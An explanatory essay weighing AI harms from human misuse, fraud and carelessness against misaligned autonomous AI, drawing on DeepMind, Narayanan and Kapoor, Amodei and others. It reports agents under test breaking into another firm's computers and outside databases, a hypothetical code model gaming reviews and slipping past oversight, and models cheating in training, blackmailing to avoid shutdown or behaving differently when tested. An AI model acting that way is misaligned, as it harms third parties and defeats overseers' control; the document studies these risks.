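# Human misuse, fraud and incompetence versus autonomous AI: which is the greater near-term risk, and how they compound

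## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do damage because people use it badly or because AI systems act in ways nobody asked for. Researchers, executives, journalists and politicians disagree about which is the greater danger over roughly the next five years. One camp points to crime, fraud, carelessness and abuse of power, all of which AI can make cheaper and faster. The other points to AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them and that people may one day be unable to stop. Many on each side agree that both dangers are real, but disagree about their size, their timing and where money and attention should go.

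Three cases illustrate the dispute. In the first, a criminal uses an AI system to phone pensioners in the cloned voices of their grandchildren and ask for money. In the second, a company sells hospitals an untested AI system for sorting emergency patients, and the system sends some very ill people home. In the third, an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and making its own choices) breaks into another firm's computers because doing so helps it finish its task. Agents under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did this to the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

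The three cases differ in who intended the harm and who could have prevented it. In the telephone fraud, the criminal intended it, and could have prevented it, as perhaps could the bank or the firm that supplied the voice software. Nobody intended harm at the hospital. The supplier wanted sales, and could have prevented the harm by running tests. Nobody at OpenAI asked for the break-in, but it was hardly a slip, since it took the agents many coordinated steps. OpenAI could have left its safeguards on. According to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), the company had deliberately removed some to see how far the system would go.

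A human could therefore have prevented the harm in every case, but intended it in only one. Much of the dispute comes from people answering different questions. The columnist Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, tells readers to worry about "the humans, not the machines", citing as evidence that people set up every one of the recent incidents and then looked away. That is a point about prevention, and someone who fears autonomous AI can accept all of it. That person worries about a harmful course of action that no human chose, because a safeguard against malicious customers does nothing when the customer is honest.

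The argument sharpened in September 2026. The two triggers, according to *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026), were the Hugging Face attack and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the idea and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Critics answered that people were the real danger. One of them, the journalist Franzen, was more afraid of "fellow humans using AI to kill and harm one another" (*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026).

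### The vocabulary

Both camps use alarming words loosely. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would count, even if everyone stayed alive. A catastrophe is harm that kills many thousands of people or more, or does comparable damage, but from which humanity could still recover. Some writers set a much higher threshold. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve "catastrophic" for harm that reaches about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. A cyberattack that killed fifty thousand hospital patients would be a catastrophe by the lower threshold but would fall far short of theirs.

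Misuse means that a person or organisation deliberately uses AI to do harm. Grift is making money by deceiving, faking or overselling, whether or not it is a crime. The telephone fraud is both grift and misuse, whereas a start-up that advertises an accuracy its product has never reached is only grift. Incompetence is harm from carelessness, ignorance or poor judgement by the people who build, buy or run AI.

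Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A system has "aims" in this sense if its behaviour steers towards some result, whether or not it has anything like human desire. A familiar form of misalignment is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task by cheating instead of doing what was wanted. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a hypothetical case. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match skilled people across a wide range of tasks.) Training rewards a code-writing system each time human reviewers let its code into use. The system learns to get code accepted rather than to write good code, so it produces weak tests that are easy to pass and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. Later, when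 its developers trust it more and check it less, it slips in a flaw that lets it release code without review. At its extreme, misalignment could lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems acting against their wishes.

One more idea matters to both camps. AI leverage is the increase in what one person or organisation can do, for good or ill, because AI does the work. Large crimes have always needed accomplices, and accomplices want paying, lose their nerve and talk to the police. Shah and colleagues expect AI to weaken that brake, by putting weapons expertise and "a large workforce" in the hands of a single user. Their illustration is that one person today can use a car as a weapon, and one person in future may be able to use a fleet of cars. AI may also help attackers hide, and it changes faster than police forces, laws and social norms can adapt. But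 leverage is neutral about motive. The same paper expects AI to let individuals and small organisations take on problems that only large, well-funded institutions could tackle before. It multiplies carelessness too, since one untested product can repeat the same error in every hospital that buys it. And an agent able to do a month of skilled work for a fraudster is also able to do a month of skilled work that nobody ordered, which is why the two dangers tend to grow together. (Uplift is the narrower, measurable quantity: the difference AI makes to how fast, how widely or how well someone can do a harmful task.)

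### How researchers sort the risks

The standard classification comes from the DeepMind paper, which names four areas of risk.

| Area | What happens | Main driver | Example in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | An AI gives answers that convince human checkers, though it has the information to know they are wrong |
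| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | The world is complex | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance |
| Structural risk | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities |

Shah and colleagues sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the remedy depends on it. A developer can counter misuse by vetting customers, watching for suspicious requests and guarding the model from theft. To counter misalignment, the developer needs better training and oversight, and should treat the system as an untrusted insider.

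The paper gives the word "knowingly" a technical meaning. A harmful output counts as misaligned if its cause lies inside the system or its training, where someone could in principle find it, even if the system can't put it into words. If the cause lies outside, in facts the system never had, the output is a mistake. For example, a joke about death that reaches a user at a funeral is a mistake if nobody told the AI about the funeral. A loan-scoring program that marks applicants down for belonging to a minority is misaligned. Misalignment therefore ranges from biased loan decisions to an AI that deliberately deceives and disempowers people. Those who say it is already common and those who call it science fiction may simply have opposite ends of that range in mind.

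Shah and colleagues then set aside two of their four areas, structural risks and mistakes. They leave out structural risks because these mostly need new norms and institutions, which an AI developer cannot create alone. They argue that ordinary safety engineering can address mistakes, which are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to do severe harm. They allow two exceptions: research in which an AI invents something dangerous without recognising the danger, and military use, where competition may push armed forces to deploy AI despite the risk. The military exception no longer looks hypothetical, since CNN reported in September 2026 that an AI-assisted intelligence report had wrongly placed nuclear weapon components on a Chinese ship, and that US forces scrambled to intercept it. *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026), a fiercely anti-war newsletter that relays the story, adds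 that aircraft were already in the air when human intelligence caught the error.

The scheme grew out of an older division of AI risk into misuse and accidents, which most analysts used in 2019. An accident meant any harm from a system that behaved in unintended ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this division considers only the immediate cause of harm, either the person who misused a system or the system that failed. They added structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that make harm likely whoever is involved. Their example is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise and so helped to bring on a world war, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. They suggest that, with an avalanche,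 it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, which keeps misuse and structure and in effect splits accidents into two classes, according to what the system "knew".

Shah and colleagues say their scheme is "not a categorization" because its areas overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the laboratory, which would be both misuse and misalignment. Other writers object to sorting harms by fault at all. The gap that causes the most difficulty when comparing the risks from people and from AI concerns money.

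### Where grift and carelessness fall

The start-up that sells an AI product it knows to be unreliable does not fit neatly under misuse, misalignment, mistakes or structural risk as the DeepMind paper defines them. Misuse requires a user who wants to cause harm and acts against the developer's intent, but this seller is the developer and only wants revenue. Misalignment does not fit because the system may be doing exactly what its makers built it to do. Nor is this a mistake in the paper's sense, which depends on the AI not knowing it would cause harm, because the seller knew the product was unreliable. Structural risk comes closer, especially if competitors would make the same sale. But structural harms are by definition those that changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented, and an honest seller would have prevented this one.

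The grifter's defining trait is indifference to the damage. Criminal law has a similar concept, recklessness, but the usual classifications of AI risk have no category for it. Grey and Segerie, who sort risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects, come closest. They treat corporate indifference, in which companies accept known risks because profits are at stake, as an "amplifier" that makes every kind of risk more likely and more severe. That seems about right as far as it goes, but treating indifference only as an amplifier means that a count of harms by category will record the damage under other headings, making grift look smaller than it is.

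Incompetence is nearly as hard to classify. In early 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed someone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a technical accident, but the machine was not at fault. The crash can be described as bad judgement by engineers, a company putting appearances before safety, or the predictable result of a race between companies. All three descriptions are true, and each suggests a different remedy.

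### Four meanings of "greater risk"

Suppose somebody says that misuse is a greater risk than misaligned AI. They could mean any of these:

1. Misuse is likelier to cause harm soon.
2. Misuse will do more expected harm.
3. Misuse is likelier to end civilisation.
4. Misuse deserves more effort.

People slide from one to another constantly, and none of the steps is automatic.

Likelihood is the easiest to check, provided the speaker says how much harm is in question. If any amount counts, criminal misuse is well ahead, and AI impersonation in scam calls is already familiar. But a count of small frauds doesn't show whether misuse is also more likely to cause a catastrophe within five years.

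Expected harm is the chance of each outcome multiplied by its size, added up over all outcomes, so a rare disaster can outweigh a common one. The total is sensitive to the probabilities used, as an invented example shows. If misuse has a 50% chance over five years of causing a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 50,000 deaths. If misaligned AI has a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll is 800,000, sixteen times as many. If that chance is instead one in a million, the toll is 8,000, and misuse is the larger risk. The ranking changes at about one in 160,000, and nobody can measure a probability that small for an event without precedent. Actual estimates are far from that threshold. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%.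 Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, quoted by Hiltzik, calls such figures "prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that no one can test.

The claim about ending civilisation compares only the worst outcomes, which misuse could cause as well as misaligned AI. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press explainer on the September warnings, gives as an example of criminal misuse the creation and spread of a disease that kills most of the world's population. Existential risk can also be accumulative, meaning that it comes from many smaller harms that add up and weaken society rather than from a single event. Ordinary fraud and carelessness could matter a great deal to this kind of risk. A person can therefore be certain that misuse does more damage every year and still think misaligned AI is more likely to end civilisation, or hold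 the reverse.

Effort depends on what an extra year of work or an extra million dollars would change, which the other three leave out. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that existential risk gets media hype "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". He may be right about the likelihood, but how much attention the risk deserves also depends on the size of the loss and on what attention achieves. People on the other side leave a similar gap when they argue from the horror of extinction straight to a budget. Amodei at least addresses the difficulty. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, complains that talk of doomsday distracts from public regulators who "no longer function".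 That complaint could be sound even if the doomsday estimates were also sound.

Work to reduce one risk can also increase the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI and human misuse of well-aligned AGI could both be catastrophic. Many current alignment techniques, they argue, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want is more useful to people who want to cause serious harm. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Until developers have such methods, people who prioritize misaligned AI may increase the risk of misuse by funding alignment work.

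## The case that people are the nearer danger

Far more people want to do serious harm than ever manage it. Those who see people as the nearer danger expect AI to close that gap before any AI system becomes a threat in its own right. At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. Many people already want to defraud, sabotage or kill.
2. Most of them do limited damage because they lack skill, helpers or money.
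3. AI supplies skill and labour at very little cost.
4. An obedient AI is enough for this, so criminals need not wait for machines to become more autonomous.
5. A catastrophe caused by AI acting on its own would require more autonomous machines.
6. Serious harm from people will therefore come first.

The argument starts from the observations that harmful intent is common and that fraudsters already use AI to run scams on a large scale. It also includes two forecasts, that AI will be as useful to people who want to kill thousands and that autonomous AI needs further advances. The conclusion depends heavily on the second forecast, because nobody can say which harm will come first without estimating when each will arrive. The argument also assumes that banks, police forces and software makers will gain less from AI than criminals do.

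Scams fit the argument best, as *Near-Term Risks of an Obedient Artificial Intelligence*, a forum post from the early days of ChatGPT, explains. In the "Nigerian prince" fraud, a swindler sends hundreds of emails to get a handful of replies, then spends much time and skill on each person who answers. The far-fetched story saves labour by putting off all but the most gullible. The trade flourished because Nigeria had many English speakers with internet access who were poor enough to work long hours for a rare success, and a chatbot can replace all of them. Victims are hard to protect because a bank must always leave customers some way into their own accounts.

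In the same post, the author is much less worried about propaganda. Russia's Internet Research Agency had hundreds of staff and $1.25 million a month to spend, and in the author's view it made no meaningful difference to the American election of 2016. If that is right, a shortage of labour was not what limited propaganda, and cheaper labour may not change much. On hacking, the author follows the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who expected a dangerous transition and then an advantage for defenders, because software makers can use AI to find flaws before release. The limits that AI removes therefore matter far more in some crimes than in others.

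The scientist Gary Marcus made a version of this argument in March 2023, before there were capable AI agents. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he complained that much of the literature equated the risk from AI with the risk from superintelligent machines, which he did not expect soon. His immediate worry was "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and that companies connect to other software. He thought the danger depended mainly on power, usually in the form of access, rather than intelligence, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. He was alarmed that a start-up, Adept.AI, had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any program. He also thought that terrorists with AI might set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than covid-19, though he had no idea how likely this was.

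"Mediocre" no longer describes systems that can break into another company's computers. The point about access holds up better, and it applies equally to a misaligned AI, which can do little damage if nobody connects it to anything. But Marcus never meant his distinction as a ranking. He expected future systems to be harder to control and signed an open letter of concern that week. Asked to rank the dangers, he called the request a red herring and wrote that people shouldn't stop working on sepsis just because it kills fewer people than cancer.

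### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest account of a world in which people remain the main danger. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they expect its largest effects to take decades to arrive. The word doesn't mean minor, since electricity and the internet also count as normal technologies, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either. Their analysis leaves out military AI.

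AI's effects take decades because the technology must spread through society, a process called diffusion. AI methods can improve suddenly, but people must then build products from them, and firms must reorganize their work around those products. Factories gained little from electricity until owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line, nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

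Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about fifty uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as setting insurance or assessing criminal risk, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. In one cautionary example, a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis in hospital patients looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting the doctor's own diagnosis.

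On control, the essay focuses on how much power AI gets rather than how intelligent it becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they deny that more capable AI must become more powerful, because organisations decide what a system may access. An organisation can audit the system, monitor it as it runs, give it only the access its task requires and install cut-outs that stop it automatically. They also doubt that AI will do meaningfully better than people who use AI, except in a few fields such as chess where speed is decisive. They expect the market to make supervising AI a growing part of human work, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth buying.

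On this view, accidents are an ordinary problem of industrial safety. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by skimping on safety, and stopped when regulators made them bear the cost. In self-driving cars, Waymo, the cautious company, leads, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and then its business.

Misuse is harder to stop at the source. Under the DeepMind scheme, developers are supposed to watch for suspicious requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor think a model often can't recognise one. A persuasive email may be marketing or the start of a fraud, depending on what the sender does next, and the model has only the request to write it. They would rely mainly on later defences: email filters, browser warnings, staff training and, for biological weapons, checks on people who order the ingredients.

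In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory. A system might instead behave well until it had power and then turn harmful. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it.

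Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about harms that AI can cause without malfunctioning: mass surveillance, inequality, job losses, the decline of a free press, and power in fewer hands. These harms arise because people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests, which amplifies existing instabilities. A government that wants to watch its citizens, for example, is best served by a system that works perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

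The amplifier argument explains a good deal, including why better-behaved AI would not make a fraudster less dangerous. It explains the Hugging Face break-in less well, because no one had a grudge or a scheme for the agents to amplify. It is fair to say that they amplified OpenAI's carelessness, but they chose the target and planned the attack themselves, which carelessness alone does not explain.

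### After the agent incidents

Two months before that break-in, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their economics but not their views on safety. They explained that their economic and safety views rest on different arguments. Slow diffusion limits how fast AI changes the labour market, but it does not protect anyone from criminals, because an attacker has no organisation to reform and no regulator to satisfy. The amount of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on how well society can absorb the attacks that succeed.

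Perhaps the best reason to expect harm from people first is that a thief can start using an AI system in an afternoon, while a hospital may need years to adopt the same one. But an agent under test can also do harm before anyone adopts it. This counts against the 2025 essay, which located AI's risks mainly in deployment rather than development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being evaluated, and they were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

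Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discussed the incidents on 14 September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which they call their most substantial writing on AI safety since the original essay. They partly changed their view. They admit that they had paid too little attention to what can go wrong during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its progress is.

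They keep much of the framework and still regard the incidents as primarily a security failure. They think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They reject the assumption, which they attribute to the AI safety community, that an agent outside human control is catastrophic in itself, and they would rather spend an extra dollar on controlling agents than on aligning them. But in 2025 they wrote that keeping control would need no technical breakthroughs, and they now say that control is not a solved problem. They are "cautiously optimistic", and say control will keep pace with more capable agents only if people invest enough in it.

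They also claim success for their prediction of continuity, meaning that dangerous behaviour would show itself while it was still fairly harmless. This is roughly what happened. The agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. But agents that hide badly are the ones investigators catch, so although the incidents show that a warning can come early, they are weaker evidence that it always will.

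### Who gets the blame

Other critics focus on who is responsible for AI's harms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) attacked the letter within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which refers to the informal name of their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They argued that language such as the letter's "powerful digital minds" makes people trust a program's output too readily and attributes a company's decisions to the program. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their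 products put out. They listed harms that were already happening: exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

The 2026 incidents revived the argument. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objected to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that hides the important issues. In *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, the journalist Higgins (2026) looked at OpenAI agents that had failed at their assigned tasks and then got into outside databases, including Australian and American government ones. OpenAI did not appear to have restricted them from doing so. Higgins argued that calling the agents rogue excuses the company.

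Gebru spoke to Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, just after Donald Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards. She said that executives market faulty products as "superintelligent" and lobby to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

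In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. Amodei proposes that leading AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and cites the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator who works at Anthropic for a fifth of what the staff earn will sooner or later apply for a job there. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

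These critics are right about responsibility and, as with Hiltzik's point about prevention, people who fear autonomous AI can agree. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, drew both lessons at once in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*: be afraid, and regulate aggressively. But deciding who is to blame does not show how often agents will misbehave or how badly. Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and add that this would not by itself solve the problem of preventing the next incident. Higgins's example even counts against him. A new employee needs no written rule against burglary. If an agent does need one, and a customer has to think of every such rule in advance, then OpenAI was negligent and the agent was also misaligned. (Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is a separate question, about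 priorities.)

### Sooner, larger or the only danger

People who say humans are the real danger may mean that misuse will come sooner, that it is the larger risk overall, or that autonomous AI poses no risk.

The easiest claim to defend is that people will cause harm with AI sooner than AI will cause it autonomously. This is already true of small harms, and it is a reasonable forecast for catastrophes, because a human attacker already has a motive and a target, which an AI system would have to acquire. But harm from autonomous AI may follow soon after. A commenter on *Near-Term Risks of an Obedient Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that a complete hack is about as hard as any other complex job, so an AI that could carry one out from start to finish could probably do most other work too. If so, an obedient but limited AI can help only with modest crimes, and serious ones require the same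 autonomy that makes a misaligned system dangerous. Cybersecurity provides evidence for this, as Kapoor and Narayanan single out cyberattacks as an urgent risk precisely because agents can carry them out autonomously.

Few people argue that autonomous AI poses no risk at all, even when their headlines suggest it. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) comes fairly close. Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and his co-author Nobel Suhendra argue that the idea of a rogue AI is contradictory, because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to cope with any situation yet unable to notice that its instructions had become absurd. They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue a story but cannot step back to question it. On this view, the Hugging Face attack showed the limits of the agents' intelligence.

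Archer and Suhendra may be right about that, but it does little to reduce the danger to companies such as Hugging Face. A system that can break into a company to complete its plan is dangerous precisely because it cannot question that plan. They acknowledge that AI still poses risks. They reject a particular view of what goes on inside the machine, but engineers define misalignment by what a system does.

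Franzen argues that misuse is the larger risk. He expects any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and he expects people to fight back with, among other things, equally powerful AI. The first reason is hard to reconcile with his own fears, because the people he expects to kill with AI are intelligent too, and that has not made them value their victims. It also rules out only deliberate extermination, not harm done as a side effect of something else. His second reason is stronger, but it holds only if developers have learned to make the defending systems reliable, which the other camp doubts.

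The main objection to this claim is that it doesn't follow from the evidence usually offered for it. A rare disaster can outweigh many common harms, and records of fraud contain almost no information about systems unlike any that have existed. Sceptics sometimes treat this lack of precedent as evidence of safety. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, for example, calls it baseless to say that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build a smarter one. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, answers that by the same reasoning nobody could ever expect an invention before knowing how to make it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, adds that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take the prospect of imminent superintelligence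 seriously, so it would be wrong to dismiss it as the talk of charlatans. These arguments do not show that the danger from autonomous AI is large.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best reply in their essay. They separate uncertainty that more evidence can resolve from uncertainty that it probably can't. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid, because research may show that the true risk is zero, whereas further observation is unlikely to settle whether a nuclear war is coming. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't make the risk of misalignment small. Until the new measurements came in, it was right to plan for a 2% chance of impact and keep observing the asteroid.

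Kapoor and Narayanan's practical argument, which is harder to answer, is that guarding against a superintelligence could make the human dangers worse. Governments would restrict advanced AI to a few closely supervised groups. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, that would concentrate power and deprive defenders of useful tools. The restrictions might also fail. Limits on nuclear weapons work, as far as they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan expect rival states to match the best AI systems within months. They would rather spend on resilience, such as more secure networks and better biological screening, which helps whether the attacker is a criminal or a machine. Thompson objects that AI systems develop new abilities that even their developers don't expect, which makes it difficult to prepare specific defences in time.

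Resilience works against a misaligned AI only while people with their own AI can keep up with it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep up, at least in the world they describe, where AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025. They write that they "do not know" what comes after that.

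## The case that misaligned AI is the main danger

People who see misaligned AI as the main danger doubt that humans, even with AI of their own, will keep up with it for long. Their argument starts with training, which rewards AI systems for scoring well rather than for doing what people intended. If a capable system picks up the wrong aim, money, computing power and freedom from correction will help it pursue that aim, whatever it is. Once the system is more capable than its overseers, they may be unable to correct it, and an error at that point may be permanent.

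Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, make the most confident version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that a superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost everything) would kill everyone if its makers used anything like present methods. Many who share their worry are less sure, and because the argument has four steps, modest differences in confidence about each step change the overall probability a lot. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives the whole argument about a 66% chance. At 50% a step, the result is about 6%, which would still be an alarming chance of human extinction.

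### From training to loss of control

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published by Amodei in January 2026, likens this to growing something rather than building it, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, people rate a system's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the system learns to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which in effect selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. A taste for sugar helped them do that, but people now satisfy it with sweeteners that have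 no food value.

This is the best-supported step, since AI agents do cheat on their tasks without anyone asking them to. It is less clear whether a habit of cheating turns into a lasting aim that affects behaviour in other settings. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat, and trained it in real training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated and then began to misbehave in other, destructive ways, as if it had concluded that it was a "bad person". The researchers fixed this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the environments. Both sides can cite the result, since a narrow fault spread into general misbehaviour but a change of instructions got rid of it. Amodei worries that training contains a great many such traps and that developers may find some of them too late.

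Power can help an AI system achieve goals that have nothing to do with power. A system trying to prove a theorem or design a drug will do better with more computers, and it can do nothing if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown even if it has no wish to survive, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. In a laboratory test, researchers told Claude that it faced shutdown, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Models from the other major developers often did the same. Critics object that such experiments entrap the model by setting up a story in which bad behaviour is the obvious next move. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar, unintended traps. This is a reasonable argument that such behaviour could arise by accident, but it doesn't show how often it would.

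Amodei himself does not accept the strong version of this step. He thinks people who say training inevitably produces power-seeking have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. They assume a system with one narrow goal, he says, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from. Yudkowsky has replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because an AI that wants paperclips and staples has as much use for the world's steel as one that wants only paperclips. He is right, but Amodei also points out that training can teach a system how to pursue a goal as well as which goal to pursue. An honest accountant who wants a bigger house never considers embezzlement. If AI systems acquire habits like that, they may never consider every route to a goal. Some of Amodei's critics predict that these habits will wear off as systems become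 more capable than any that exist today.

Amodei prefers a weaker claim. He expects training to keep producing odd behaviours, some of them persistent and focused, and a few of those destructive. The cause needn't be a search for power. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game whose object is to defeat all the other players. In a sufficiently capable system, one such quirk could cause a disaster. This is easier to believe than what Yudkowsky and Soares say, but it is only a reason to take disaster seriously, not to think it likely.

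Developers now correct a model by noticing bad behaviour and training against it, so correction fails if they don't notice. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, compares the task ahead to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult. Bad behaviour is already getting harder to notice. During checks before release, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise that it was being tested. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it took the situation to be real, it behaved worse.

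Another way to oversee AI systems is to have them monitor one another, although Amodei warns that companies train their models in similar ways, so the monitors may share the same fault. Overseers can also examine a system's internal workings. Anthropic's researchers have matched tens of millions of features in Claude's network to ideas that people can recognise, and in principle such methods could reveal an aim that the system's behaviour conceals. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend limiting what a system can access, which doesn't require understanding it.

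All of these tools would have to work against a system cleverer than the people using them. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF and joined OpenAI's non-profit board in September 2026, thinks such a system could recruit human allies and exploit their quarrels. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) covers a lecture in which he said that if a government tried to shut the system down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies. He also believes that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), though better research could change that estimate.

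In most engineering, people learn from failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch. If a misaligned system can prevent people from switching it off, they get no second attempt. Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction of early, fairly harmless warnings answers this argument only if stronger systems fail in the same ways as weaker ones. A system that surpasses human ability can do things its predecessors could not, including successfully hiding its actions. Experiments on today's models can't settle whether it would do these things, so the most frightening step in the argument has the least evidence behind it.

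### If nobody can steer it

People add two further arguments to show that misalignment matters more than misuse, since the points above don't establish that. One is that misuse threatens extinction only when AI is very powerful. A chatbot that writes scam emails can't help anyone kill eight billion people, and an AI that could would also be dangerous if it acted without being told to. Anyone who fears extinction through misuse therefore has to fear misalignment as well.

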